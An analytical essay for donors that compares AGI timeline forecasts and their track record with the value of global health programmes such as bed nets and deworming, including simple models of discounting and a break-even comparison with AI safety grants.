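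In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption by firms and public services. They expect adoption to take decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Early evidence fits the prediction of slow adoption. Researchers who surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI found that it had changed earnings and hours by less than 1%.

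If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AGI could exist well before transformative AI does. High test scores aren't evidence against their view, since they expect AI's abilities to improve faster than people put them to use. Forecasters with short timelines answer that AI companies can adopt their own tools at once, and that automated AI research could advance rapidly without waiting for hospitals and ministries to reorganise. The two sides disagree partly about whether progress inside a few companies would be enough to change the world quickly.

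### Whether an AI crash would settle the question

By late 2025 some sceptics were arguing that AI investment was very probably a bubble. They said that businesses got little practical value from AI, that the companies selling it made no profit, and that excitement about benchmarks hid both problems. They hoped a crash would make effective altruists reconsider whether AGI was imminent. But they predicted that believers might instead reinterpret old forecasts to make them seem correct, or keep postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done for years with self-driving cars.

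A crash in AI share prices would be weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Share prices reflect expected profits, and companies can overbuild a technology that still transforms the economy later, as telecoms firms did with fibre-optic cable around 2000. High prices are equally weak evidence for short timelines, because AI that only made office workers more productive could justify a lot of investment. A crash would be stronger evidence if it followed several years without improvement in new models, but the lack of improvement would then be better evidence than the crash.

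The claim that AI has little practical value looks weaker than it did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading developers, at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. A year earlier, the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. These figures are revenue, not profit, so investors may still lose a great deal of money. The warning about moving dates is fair, and AI 2027 is the obvious forecast to test it on.

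### AI 2027 and dates that have moved

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. Many readers took the title as the group's forecast. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the schedule was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, meaning the date he thought was as likely to be too early as too late. Lifland's own median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model.

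The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

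Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the overall figure combines averages for each category to keep that one from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. Progress in coding ability ran at 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% when compared with a corrected version of the same model.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its run from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may come from leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. The forecasters also recorded clear failures. China had not gathered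 its AI companies into one national project, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had barely moved on the survey they were using.

This self-grading is unusually honest, and the scenario did better than most sceptics expected, though it was still too fast. The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in the first three months of 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group says AI has reached this milestone when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

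The forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has drifted more slowly. In August 2025 the median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests, was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, so the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25 in eleven months. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, but a donor who had planned around the first date would now be 16 months early by the newer forecast.

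### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters with strong general records have made large mistakes in the other direction. In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. According to the online post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, the superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, a 21% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2081.

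The same tournament also asked about nearer events, and the institute scored those answers in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across four questions on AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. A 2% event can happen without anyone having made a mistake, and the four questions were closely related, so these results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four separate failures would be. They are still good evidence that skill at forecasting elections and wars didn't carry over to AI.

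At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, collected predictions for 2025 from a very different group of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
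| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

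Epoch AI partly attributes the revenue miss to a starting figure that was several months old. Even with the right figure, people who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast at most about $19 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from medium to high, and it did.

The score on SWE-bench Verified was lower than forecast, probably in part because of flaws in the test. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those, or about 80 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. They make up 16% of the test, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up.

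Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, published one participant's review of their own forecasts. The forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. This participant had underrated how useful AI is, whereas the usual complaint is that enthusiasts overrate it.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has a stake in the answer, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, by a little. Todd suggests that when those leaders say something will happen in six months, it tends to happen in six to 18 months.

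Some forecasters publish every result, which guards against reporting only the flattering ones. The State of AI Report, produced yearly by the investor Nathan Benaich, had graded 69 of its predictions by 2026, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Many of them are about business and politics, so the total is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI.

### The claim that AI would write 90% of code

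In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. The site is anonymous and picks the most prominent predictions, so its tally of one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters generally, but its verdict on this claim is clearly right.

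After the deadline, Amodei said the prediction was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When pressed, he narrowed this to many teams rather than all. The original claim was about code in general, and sceptics had warned that it would be reinterpreted this way.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Eight months after Amodei's deadline, the share Anthropic reported for its own code was still a little below what he had predicted for everyone. People who dismissed the forecast as hype were right about the date, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI would be writing only a small share of Anthropic's code a year later. Todd's rule of six to 18 months fits Anthropic reasonably well, but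 Anthropic's figure isn't evidence about the rest of the world.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. If coding takes up 20% of a researcher's time, making it a thousand times faster speeds up the whole job by at most 25%, because the other 80% takes as long as before. Measured speedups are much smaller than the share of AI-written code might suggest. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers and found that early-2025 AI tools made them 19% slower. A later METR study found speedups of between 4% and 20%, though METR thinks this is too low because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, asked in April 2026, estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast.

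### Why a good benchmark forecast does not confirm a date

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat human workers at everything by 2030 were very slightly worse at predicting 2025 than people who expected it later, but chance could explain the gap. A year of accurate forecasts therefore gives no reason to prefer the earlier date. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how much high benchmark scores mean.

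To turn test scores into a date, a forecaster has to say what score would count as transformative AI and how fast scores will rise until then. The AI Futures Project used to start from METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The group now lists two weaknesses in that approach: nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for an automated coder, and people disagree about whether the trend will speed up.

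It now gives most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If today's uplift is *U*, the quantity *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂(19 / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the milestone about 21 months away. An uplift of 4, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey, and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derives from the same surveys, give about nine months. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, gives about 44 months at his doubling time. All of these inputs appear in the group's own discussion, and they put the milestone anywhere from under a year to almost four years away.

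Kokotajlo found it reassuring that three different methods gave him nearly the same date. However, he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors accept that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. More importantly, the formula covers only coding. Forecasting AI that does all of a company's research, and then transformative AI, takes further assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

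### The range of forecasts in late 2026

Some of the shortest forecasts came out in October 2026. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Hassabis cut his estimate of the time until AGI to two or three years, from three to five. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post on how these predictions will be judged, Lee (2026) notes that the latest State of AI Report ends with the forecast "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Without a definition, it may be impossible to say whether the forecast came true.

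Lee contrasts it with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which first set a demanding definition. AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals across nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In June 2026 the institute reported a median arrival date of 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The panel's superforecasters gave 2047. Under the same assumption, the 2022 superforecasters' numbers imply a median in the late 2060s, so their median has moved roughly twenty years earlier in four years, though the definitions differ somewhat.

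| Forecaster | What would arrive | Date | When they said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Superintelligence | possibly late 2027 to early 2028 | October 2026 |
| State of AI Report | AGI, undefined | 2027 | October 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
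| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, demanding definition | 2050 | April to May 2026 |

Much of this range comes from differences in definition. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers, asking some when machines would beat human workers at every task and others, chosen at random, a similar question about every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Because the two questions look nearly equivalent, the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust any single number from a survey like this.

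Hassabis's revisions are large for someone so close to the work. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. He defines AGI strictly, as a system that could work out general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911, as Einstein did by 1915. He also admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI seriously, and he leads a company that gains when people believe AGI is close. His view still deserves some weight because he can see systems that outsiders can't.

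The AI Futures Project assumes in its latest dates that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Even if its model is right, AI could arrive later than its median date, so a donor using these dates to plan a budget needs to adjust for that separately.

### What a poor record implies for a budget

The fact that forecasters are often wrong doesn't show that AGI is far away, because someone who can't reliably predict a date can't reliably rule out an early one. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the 95 predictions they studied that everyone should be much less certain, and the errors since then support that conclusion. How this should change a donor's beliefs depends on where they started. Someone whose best guess is 2028 should mostly give more probability to the 2030s, the 2040s and beyond, because hardly any earlier dates remain. Someone whose best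 guess is 2060 should allow a larger chance of AGI within ten years.

The first premise of the argument for reallocation, that transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years, is therefore too strong. The record supports taking that possibility seriously, but the confidence implied by "probably" comes mostly from models with uncertain inputs and from people close to the AI companies. Defenders of AI spending often reply that even a 10% chance this decade would be enough to justify it. That may be true, but it concedes that timelines alone don't settle the question, and the argument then depends on what AI grants achieve.

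Suppose a donor finds two forecasts equally believable, one giving an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and the other 10%. Averaging them gives 45%. Moving the whole health budget to AI because AGI is coming, or refusing to fund any AI work because it isn't, would mean ignoring about half of the donor's own beliefs. Planning around a single date near the middle of the range, such as 2035, would be no safer, because neither forecast gives that date an especially high probability. The right split depends on how much each kind of grant is worth if transformative AI arrives early and if it arrives late, which the forecasts don't measure.

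Donors can limit the harm from being wrong by committing money for a year or two at a time and writing down beforehand what evidence would make them change course. Forecasts of revenue, measured uplift and performance on new kinds of work are more useful for this than another expert's median date for AI's arrival, because donors can check them within a year. The evidence probably won't settle the question in time, though. Early in 2026 the *AI 2027* team guessed that even by the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether their scenario's rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

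## Whether advanced AI would make global health work pointless

A donor who expects advanced AI soon still has to explain why it would make health programmes pointless. People who believe this usually have one of three futures in mind. In the first, aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, solves the problems that health charities work on. In the second, misaligned AI kills everyone, including the people the charities saved. In the third, AI changes the world so much that nobody can tell today which programmes will still make sense, so donors should hold their money until that becomes clear. A donor unsure which future to expect might give some weight to each and conclude that health giving hardly matters in any of them.

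### Whether AI would end malaria anyway

Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, asks why anyone who expects aligned superintelligence would spend money on problems it will probably solve. One commenter answered that even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and end all disease, many children would die of malaria in the meantime. Reid cites the World Health Organization's estimate that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, and his breakdown implies that about 435,000 of them were African children under five. At that rate, malaria would kill more than two million African children under five in five years.

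Albert also assumes that inventing a cure is most of the work. Somebody then has to turn it into a product that works outside a laboratory, regulators have to approve it, governments have to buy it, and health workers have to hand it out. Doctors have had effective drug combinations for HIV since the 1990s, but many patients in poor countries get them only because rich governments pay. When the United States cut its aid in 2025, it removed much of the money and infrastructure behind that treatment. One projection is that the American cuts will cause 14 million deaths across all diseases between 2025 and 2030, which better medicine would not prevent.

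Funders who take transformative AI seriously expect delivery to remain a problem. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) sets out Coefficient Giving's thinking about a future in which AI packs decades of biological progress into a few years. Approval and distribution would then limit progress more than discovery would. AI might also speed up drug development unevenly, helping a great deal with designing molecules but much less with laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing.

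The research organisation Rethink Priorities reached a similar view in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). It considers AI most promising against burdens that come with a tropical climate, such as disease and heat. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the global disease burden but less than 1% of research spending, so faster and cheaper drug discovery could help a lot. But unless their incentives change, drug companies will keep using AI for diseases whose sufferers can pay. New diagnostic tests will also still need supply chains and trained staff.

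The same report is more pessimistic about poverty. Countries have most reliably grown rich by using cheap labour to make goods for export, and automation in rich countries could remove that advantage. Governments could also use AI to watch their citizens and suppress protest, which would reduce one of the pressures on them to provide public services. If both happened, poor countries might need health aid for longer even as medicine improved.

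People who expect rapid change reasonably answer that an enormously richer world could easily pay for all of this. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post about how GiveWell values future benefits, thinks the delay would be long enough to matter much only under an unusual definition of transformative AI (TAI) or great pessimism about certain scientific problems. Growth would certainly make delivery easier. But the world can already afford nets at $6 each, and much of the DRC would still have missed its next net campaign if GiveWell hadn't stepped in. A donor who expects AI to end malaria within a few years of TAI's arrival needs to explain who will pay and why they will start paying then.

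Malaria is one of the problems AI is more likely to solve. Scientific advances such as better vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild mosquitoes) could reduce it sharply, and AI is better at science than at politics. No industry profits from malaria, so hardly anyone has a reason to use AI to spread it. Animal charities face a harder problem because meat companies will also use AI.

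The argument that AI will solve everything applies to more than health work. If superintelligence will solve malaria, it might solve AI safety too, and people doing safety research today would be wasting their time. Albert partly accepts this and wants more money for getting AI systems to do the safety research. But safety researchers have to succeed before anyone builds a dangerous superintelligence. Children who will catch malaria before then also need help sooner than superintelligence could provide it.

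### Whether a likely catastrophe makes saving lives pointless

If AI killed everyone in 2033, a child saved by a bed net in 2028 would live five more years instead of perhaps sixty. For someone who thinks this is the most likely outcome, averting a death today is worth much less than GiveWell assumes.

A worldwide nuclear war would also cut short the lives that health charities save, but hardly anyone thinks the charities should close until that risk has gone. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and one in ten from AI. That hundredfold difference is a very good reason to spend more on reducing AI risk. But it does little to reduce the value of bed nets, because Ord's estimate leaves a nine in ten chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, in which case the children saved by the nets can grow up.

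Predictions that one technology will leave only extreme outcomes have a poor record. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons changed international politics, but conventional armies, diplomacy and vaccination programmes still mattered. AI may turn out differently. Even so, a donor who stops giving to global health on these grounds has to believe that catastrophe is both likely and close, and many people who worry about AI believe only that it is possible.

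### Whether donors should wait

The case for waiting is that AI will change costs, laws, economies and perhaps which diseases matter, so today's best programme may look like a poor choice in ten years. One reply is that donors would always know more if they waited, so the same argument would justify never giving. Charities that lose their funding also lose staff and expertise, which they would need when donors resumed giving. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a programme less valuable in expectation. If AI is as likely to raise its value as to lower it by the same amount, the expected value stays the same.

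Waiting makes sense when a donor might learn something that changes the decision. A donor could learn a lot from the next three years of AI development about how to choose a twenty-year plan for a country's hospitals, but almost nothing relevant to buying nets for the next rainy season, because the nets will protect people before most of the uncertainty is resolved. The argument also applies to AI projects, many of which will address systems and laws that won't exist in a few years.

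### How much of a net's value survives

A simple model shows how much the length of a programme matters. Suppose a net protects children for three years, with equal benefit throughout, and each year carries a fixed chance *p* of an event that ends the benefit. The event could be a cure, a catastrophe or anything else. If it is equally likely to come at any point in the year, the chance that it has not happened after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Averaging that chance over a programme lasting *T* years gives the share of the value that a donor should expect to keep:

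share kept = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*) / (−*T* × ln(1 − *p*))

| Yearly chance of the event | Chance within ten years | Kept by a three-year net | Kept by a twenty-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.271 / 0.316 = 86% | 0.878 / 2.107 = 42% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.657 / 1.070 = 61% | 0.999 / 7.133 = 14% |

Even a 10% annual chance of the event is a short timeline, and a 30% annual chance means an even chance that it comes within two years. GiveWell's Ugandan nets, at 15.5 times its cash benchmark, would fall to about 13 times at 10% a year and to between nine and ten times at 30%. GiveWell would still fund them in either case, because its bar is six times the benchmark. A twenty-year programme that started at 15.5 times would fall to about 6.5 times at 10% a year and about two times at 30%.

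Real nets wear out, so more of their benefit comes early than this model assumes. At the rate of wear GiveWell found in the DRC, a net keeps about 88% of its value in the milder case and 67% in the severe one. But if the campaign happens two years after the grant, the delay adds two years of risk, and the three-year figures in the table drop to 69% and 30%.

The event in the model also has to change what happens to children in Ugandan or Congolese villages, which requires much more than AGI existing in a Californian data centre. One forum commenter concluded that AI should not affect a donor's interest in nets unless the donor expects it to end malaria or human life within about four years. Lowering the yearly chance to allow for the delay between AGI and its effects in those villages would bring the net's share back up.

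### What a saved life is worth if AI changes its length

The model gives full value to a death averted before transformative AI arrives, but most of that value comes from the decades the person lives after that, which AI could shorten or lengthen. Suppose a bed net saves a child who would live sixty more years without transformative AI, and transformative AI arrives in ten years. A catastrophe at that point would cut the sixty years to ten, while medicine that slowed ageing might extend them to 110.

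With a 10% chance of the catastrophe and a 20% chance of the longer life, the child can expect 65 more years, which is more than without AI. With a 50% chance of the catastrophe and no chance of the longer life, the child can expect 35. Because the catastrophe would take away 50 years and the longer life would add 50, AI lowers the child's expected years only if the catastrophe is more likely than the longer life.

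Commenters on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* similarly argued that a donor should discount life-saving programmes only by the chance of a global catastrophe. The post's writer agreed that the point had force and suggested that the best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today might be over 100. On this view, if aligned AI is coming soon, it is more important to keep children alive until it arrives.

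Surviving the arrival of AI might bring people several extra decades, or centuries. That possibility is a good reply to the claim that AI makes saved lives worthless, but it is a risky argument for bed nets because it also makes reducing the chance that AI kills everyone more valuable. A health advocate who counts those extra years for a child protected by a bed net has to count them for everyone whom AI safety work might protect.

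The income benefit, about a third of the Ugandan nets' modelled value, is easier to judge because extra earnings would matter less in a much richer economy. Removing it lowers the nets from 15.5 times the benchmark to about 10.5. In the model's severe case, without the income benefit, the nets are at about 6.5, just above GiveWell's bar, and a two-year wait for the nets would then put them well below the bar.

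### Which programmes are most exposed

Deworming, which clears parasitic worms from children, is an example of a programme whose value depends mostly on income decades later. GiveWell discounts future benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. At the time of *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, GiveWell used a rate of 4% a year, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that some major change would stop the benefit from arriving.

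The post argued that 1.4% was too low. It started from an estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, then eighteen years away. If the yearly chance *x* is constant, (1 − *x*)^18 = 0.5, which gives 3.8% a year. A survey of 738 experts, with a median of 2059, gives 1.9%. After allowing for changes unrelated to AI, the post used overall rates of 7% and 5%. The value of GiveWell's deworming charities fell by 45–46% at the 7% rate and by 19% at the 5% rate.

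The effect is so large because distant benefits keep a substantial share of their value after discounting. A dollar of benefit twenty years away is worth about 46 cents at a 4% discount rate and 26 cents at 7%. Forecasts of AI's arrival have become shorter since the post appeared, so a similar calculation today would probably produce a bigger loss. However, the post assumed the benefit ends when AI arrives, and acknowledged that the poorest countries might feel the effects some years later. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* reaches the same conclusion about deworming more simply, arguing that raising someone's future income is much less exciting to fund if AI goes well and growth is extremely fast.

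| Programme | When most of the benefit comes | How advanced AI might change its value |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A, or preventive antibiotics for infants | Within about a year | Hardly at all |
| Malaria nets | Within about three years of distribution | A little, and more if the grant pays for a later campaign |
| Deworming | In adult earnings, decades later | A large loss if growth makes the extra income unimportant |
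| Research to find new drugs | Often after ten years or more | A large loss if AI can soon do it faster and cheaper |
| Long campaigns to change policy | After years or decades | A loss if governments and economies change first, a gain if policy is what holds back new medicines |
| Clinical trial sites and drug regulators in poor countries | After several years | A gain if AI produces many new drugs to test and approve |

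The last rows show that slow work doesn't always suffer. Mousa lists trial infrastructure and regulatory capacity in poor countries among the investments that take a long time to build and would matter more if AI sped up drug discovery. Funders of laboratory research have more reason to worry, since AI may soon compete directly with the scientists they pay.

### Why short timelines can favour giving sooner

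A donor with a fixed sum for global health can spend it now or invest it and spend it later. Suppose the investment earns 7% a year and each year carries a 10% chance that health giving will no longer be needed or possible. After a year, $100 has become $107, but there is only a 90% chance of using it well, so it is worth about $96 today and the donor should give now. If the yearly chance were 5%, waiting would be worth about $102, which is slightly better than giving now. The two options are equal at about 6.5%. These calculations assume that saving a life will cost the same next year. If the cost rises, as Coefficient Giving expects, the case for giving now is stronger.

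Coefficient Giving used this reasoning in July when it gave AI as a secondary reason for raising its 2026 commitment. If AI that goes well will reduce the need for health giving, then people who come to think such AI is more likely, or closer, have a reason to spend a fixed pot of health money faster. Coefficient Giving noted that Berger and Reid have different timelines.

It also said that funding for the direct delivery of health programmes is easier to scale up than funding for advocacy or scientific research. This difference is unrelated to AI, but it means a funder in a hurry will tend to choose the same programmes that lose least in the model above.

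Coefficient Giving then left AI out of its explanation. In September it restated its reasons for faster health spending as the expected money and the time charities need to grow. In November Reid said the reasoning for the new commitments was "largely the same" as in July. He attributed the increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster, and gave the same two reasons in support. The omission might reflect a change of view or just a shorter explanation. Either way, the money for 2027 and 2028 is poor evidence that a large funder is betting on short timelines.

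Some individual donors also think this way. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* compares fast and slow ways of helping people and animals alive now, and argues that shorter timelines make the fast ones relatively better. A commenter in the discussion *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* wrote that growing worry about transformative AI had made them more interested in having an effect quickly. Donors who dislike the idea of making no difference have another reason to prefer quick results, since a slow project has more time to fail.

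A critic of Cook's post wrote that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to become convinced that AGI is coming soon and respond by spending heavily on quick benefits, instead of preparing for the change or influencing it. The criticism is fair if the funder can influence AI. One person who answered Albert didn't believe that their own money or time could have any effect on it, and such a donor has the same reason as ScienceMon to give to health quickly. A large foundation with expert staff would find it harder to claim that it has no influence.

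### Pricing AGI into health grants

Funders can respond to AI by changing which health work they fund, without abandoning health. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, urges grantmakers outside AI to make this kind of change. Conrad funds work on alternatives to meat, thinks there is at least an even chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years, and is about 70% confident that some version of the argument is right. An even chance within six years is about 11% a year. At that rate, a three-year bed net keeps about 85% of its value in the model, so nets come out well even on Conrad's forecast.

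Conrad's advice, which is mostly about new grants, is that funders should ask what would hold their field back if science sped up, and fund more work on that. For meat alternatives, the answer might be regulation, since AI could make the products cheaper but couldn't make it legal to sell them. Conrad also expects that most fields have projects outside their usual strategies that would do ten to a hundred times as much good as a normal grant if advanced AI came soon, though the post gives no worked example from health. Conrad also advises grantmakers to follow AI closely enough to notice a turning point, and to use AI tools in their own research.

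Conrad compares the situation with the 2024 American election. By Conrad's account, health and climate funders had not planned for a Donald Trump victory, though the odds were roughly even, and were unprepared for his administration's aid cuts. The comparison slightly overstates the case for preparation, because everyone knew the date of the election and could read the candidates' views, whereas nobody knows when AGI might arrive or which policies would come with it. Preparing is still cheap relative to the budgets involved, especially when a project would be useful with or without AGI. One reply to Conrad called the emphasis on such projects the best part of the argument.

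Coefficient Giving has begun to do something like this. Its request for proposals on health and transformative AI, which Mousa wrote, invites ideas such as a map of the bottlenecks in drug development and early planning for an institution that would bring AI's benefits to the poor. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on it, less than 1% of what it has committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. That seems about right for an area where nobody yet knows what works.

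Another commenter found it strange that Conrad had moved so far towards short timelines without asking whether to leave for a job closer to AI. Conrad agreed and had been considering such a move for months, but thought most grantmakers were better placed in the fields they knew. Conrad also admitted that adapting one's existing work might be a form of denial.

### When a partial loss still matters

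Few people believe that AI would make health work worthless. A more careful claim is that AI would remove 50–90% of its value, which would still be a strong reason to move money. In the model, twenty-year programmes do lose that much, 58% in the milder case and 86% in the severe one. Nets lose 14% and 39% in the same two cases. They lose 70% only if a donor expects the event within about two years and also has to wait two years for the campaign.

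Defenders of health work object to discounting the value of all of it, because AI could also make some problems worse, which would make work on them more valuable. For example, Mousa worries that automation could shrink the tax revenue that pays for health systems in poor countries. Sceptics reply that an idea that looked good before anyone considered AI will seldom look much better afterwards. That seems right as a rule of thumb for existing programmes, since people designed them for a world without such AI, but it is a bad guide to work that funders have not tried yet, such as preparing drug regulators for many more new medicines.

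How much a partial loss matters also depends on what the money would do elsewhere. Halving the value of the Ugandan nets would leave them at nearly eight times GiveWell's benchmark, so judged alone, they would still be worth funding. But if an AI grant had looked 10% less effective than the nets before the adjustment, it would now look almost twice as good, and the donor should switch. The adjustment would not affect the donor's choice if the AI grant had originally looked a hundred times better or worse than the nets.

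None of this rebuts supporters of AI work who accept that health programmes keep most of their value but argue that AI grants do more good.

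## Comparing a proven cost per life with an estimated chance of averting catastrophe

People often defend the claim that averting an AI catastrophe outweighs global health work by counting the enormous number of people who might be born if humanity survives. Others think the claim holds even for donors who care only about people alive now. Global health advocates will find that version harder to dismiss, because both sides are then counting present lives.

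### The break-even calculation

For people alive now, the benefit of an AI safety grant is

expected lives saved = population × chance of transformative AI in the period × chance that it kills everyone × share of that risk the money removes.

Suppose transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within the donor's planning period and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then 5%. With 8.3 billion people in the world, this means an expected 415 million deaths, and a grant that removed 1% of that risk would save about four million lives on average.

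At $5,000 a life, spending $1 billion on nets saves 200,000 people, or 2.4 of every 100,000 people alive. To save as many people in expectation, $1 billion of AI safety work must cut the risk of extinction by 2.4 in 100,000. If the risk is 5%, that means removing about 1/2,000 of it. For a donor who thinks transformative AI has only a 5% chance of arriving in the period, the risk is 0.5%, and the work must remove about 1/200 of it.

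| Chance transformative AI arrives | Chance it then kills everyone | Risk of extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to match nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% | about 1/3,700 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | about 1/2,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | about 1/200 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | about 1/200 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% | about 1/20 |

These figures treat all deaths alike, but a child saved by a bed net might live another sixty years, while extinction would take about forty years from the average person. Counting years instead of lives raises the required cut in risk by half, to 3.6 in 100,000. But if the money would otherwise go to a programme at GiveWell's funding bar, around $13,000 a life, the required cut falls to 0.9 in 100,000.

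The date also affects whose lives count. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates the benefit to people alive today. Lewis points out that the same cut in risk is worth less if it comes ten years later, because some of those people will have died and, on this view, the people who replaced them have little moral relevance. A donor who counts only present lives should therefore care most about near-term risks, and a late arrival of AI weakens the case a little more than the formula suggests.

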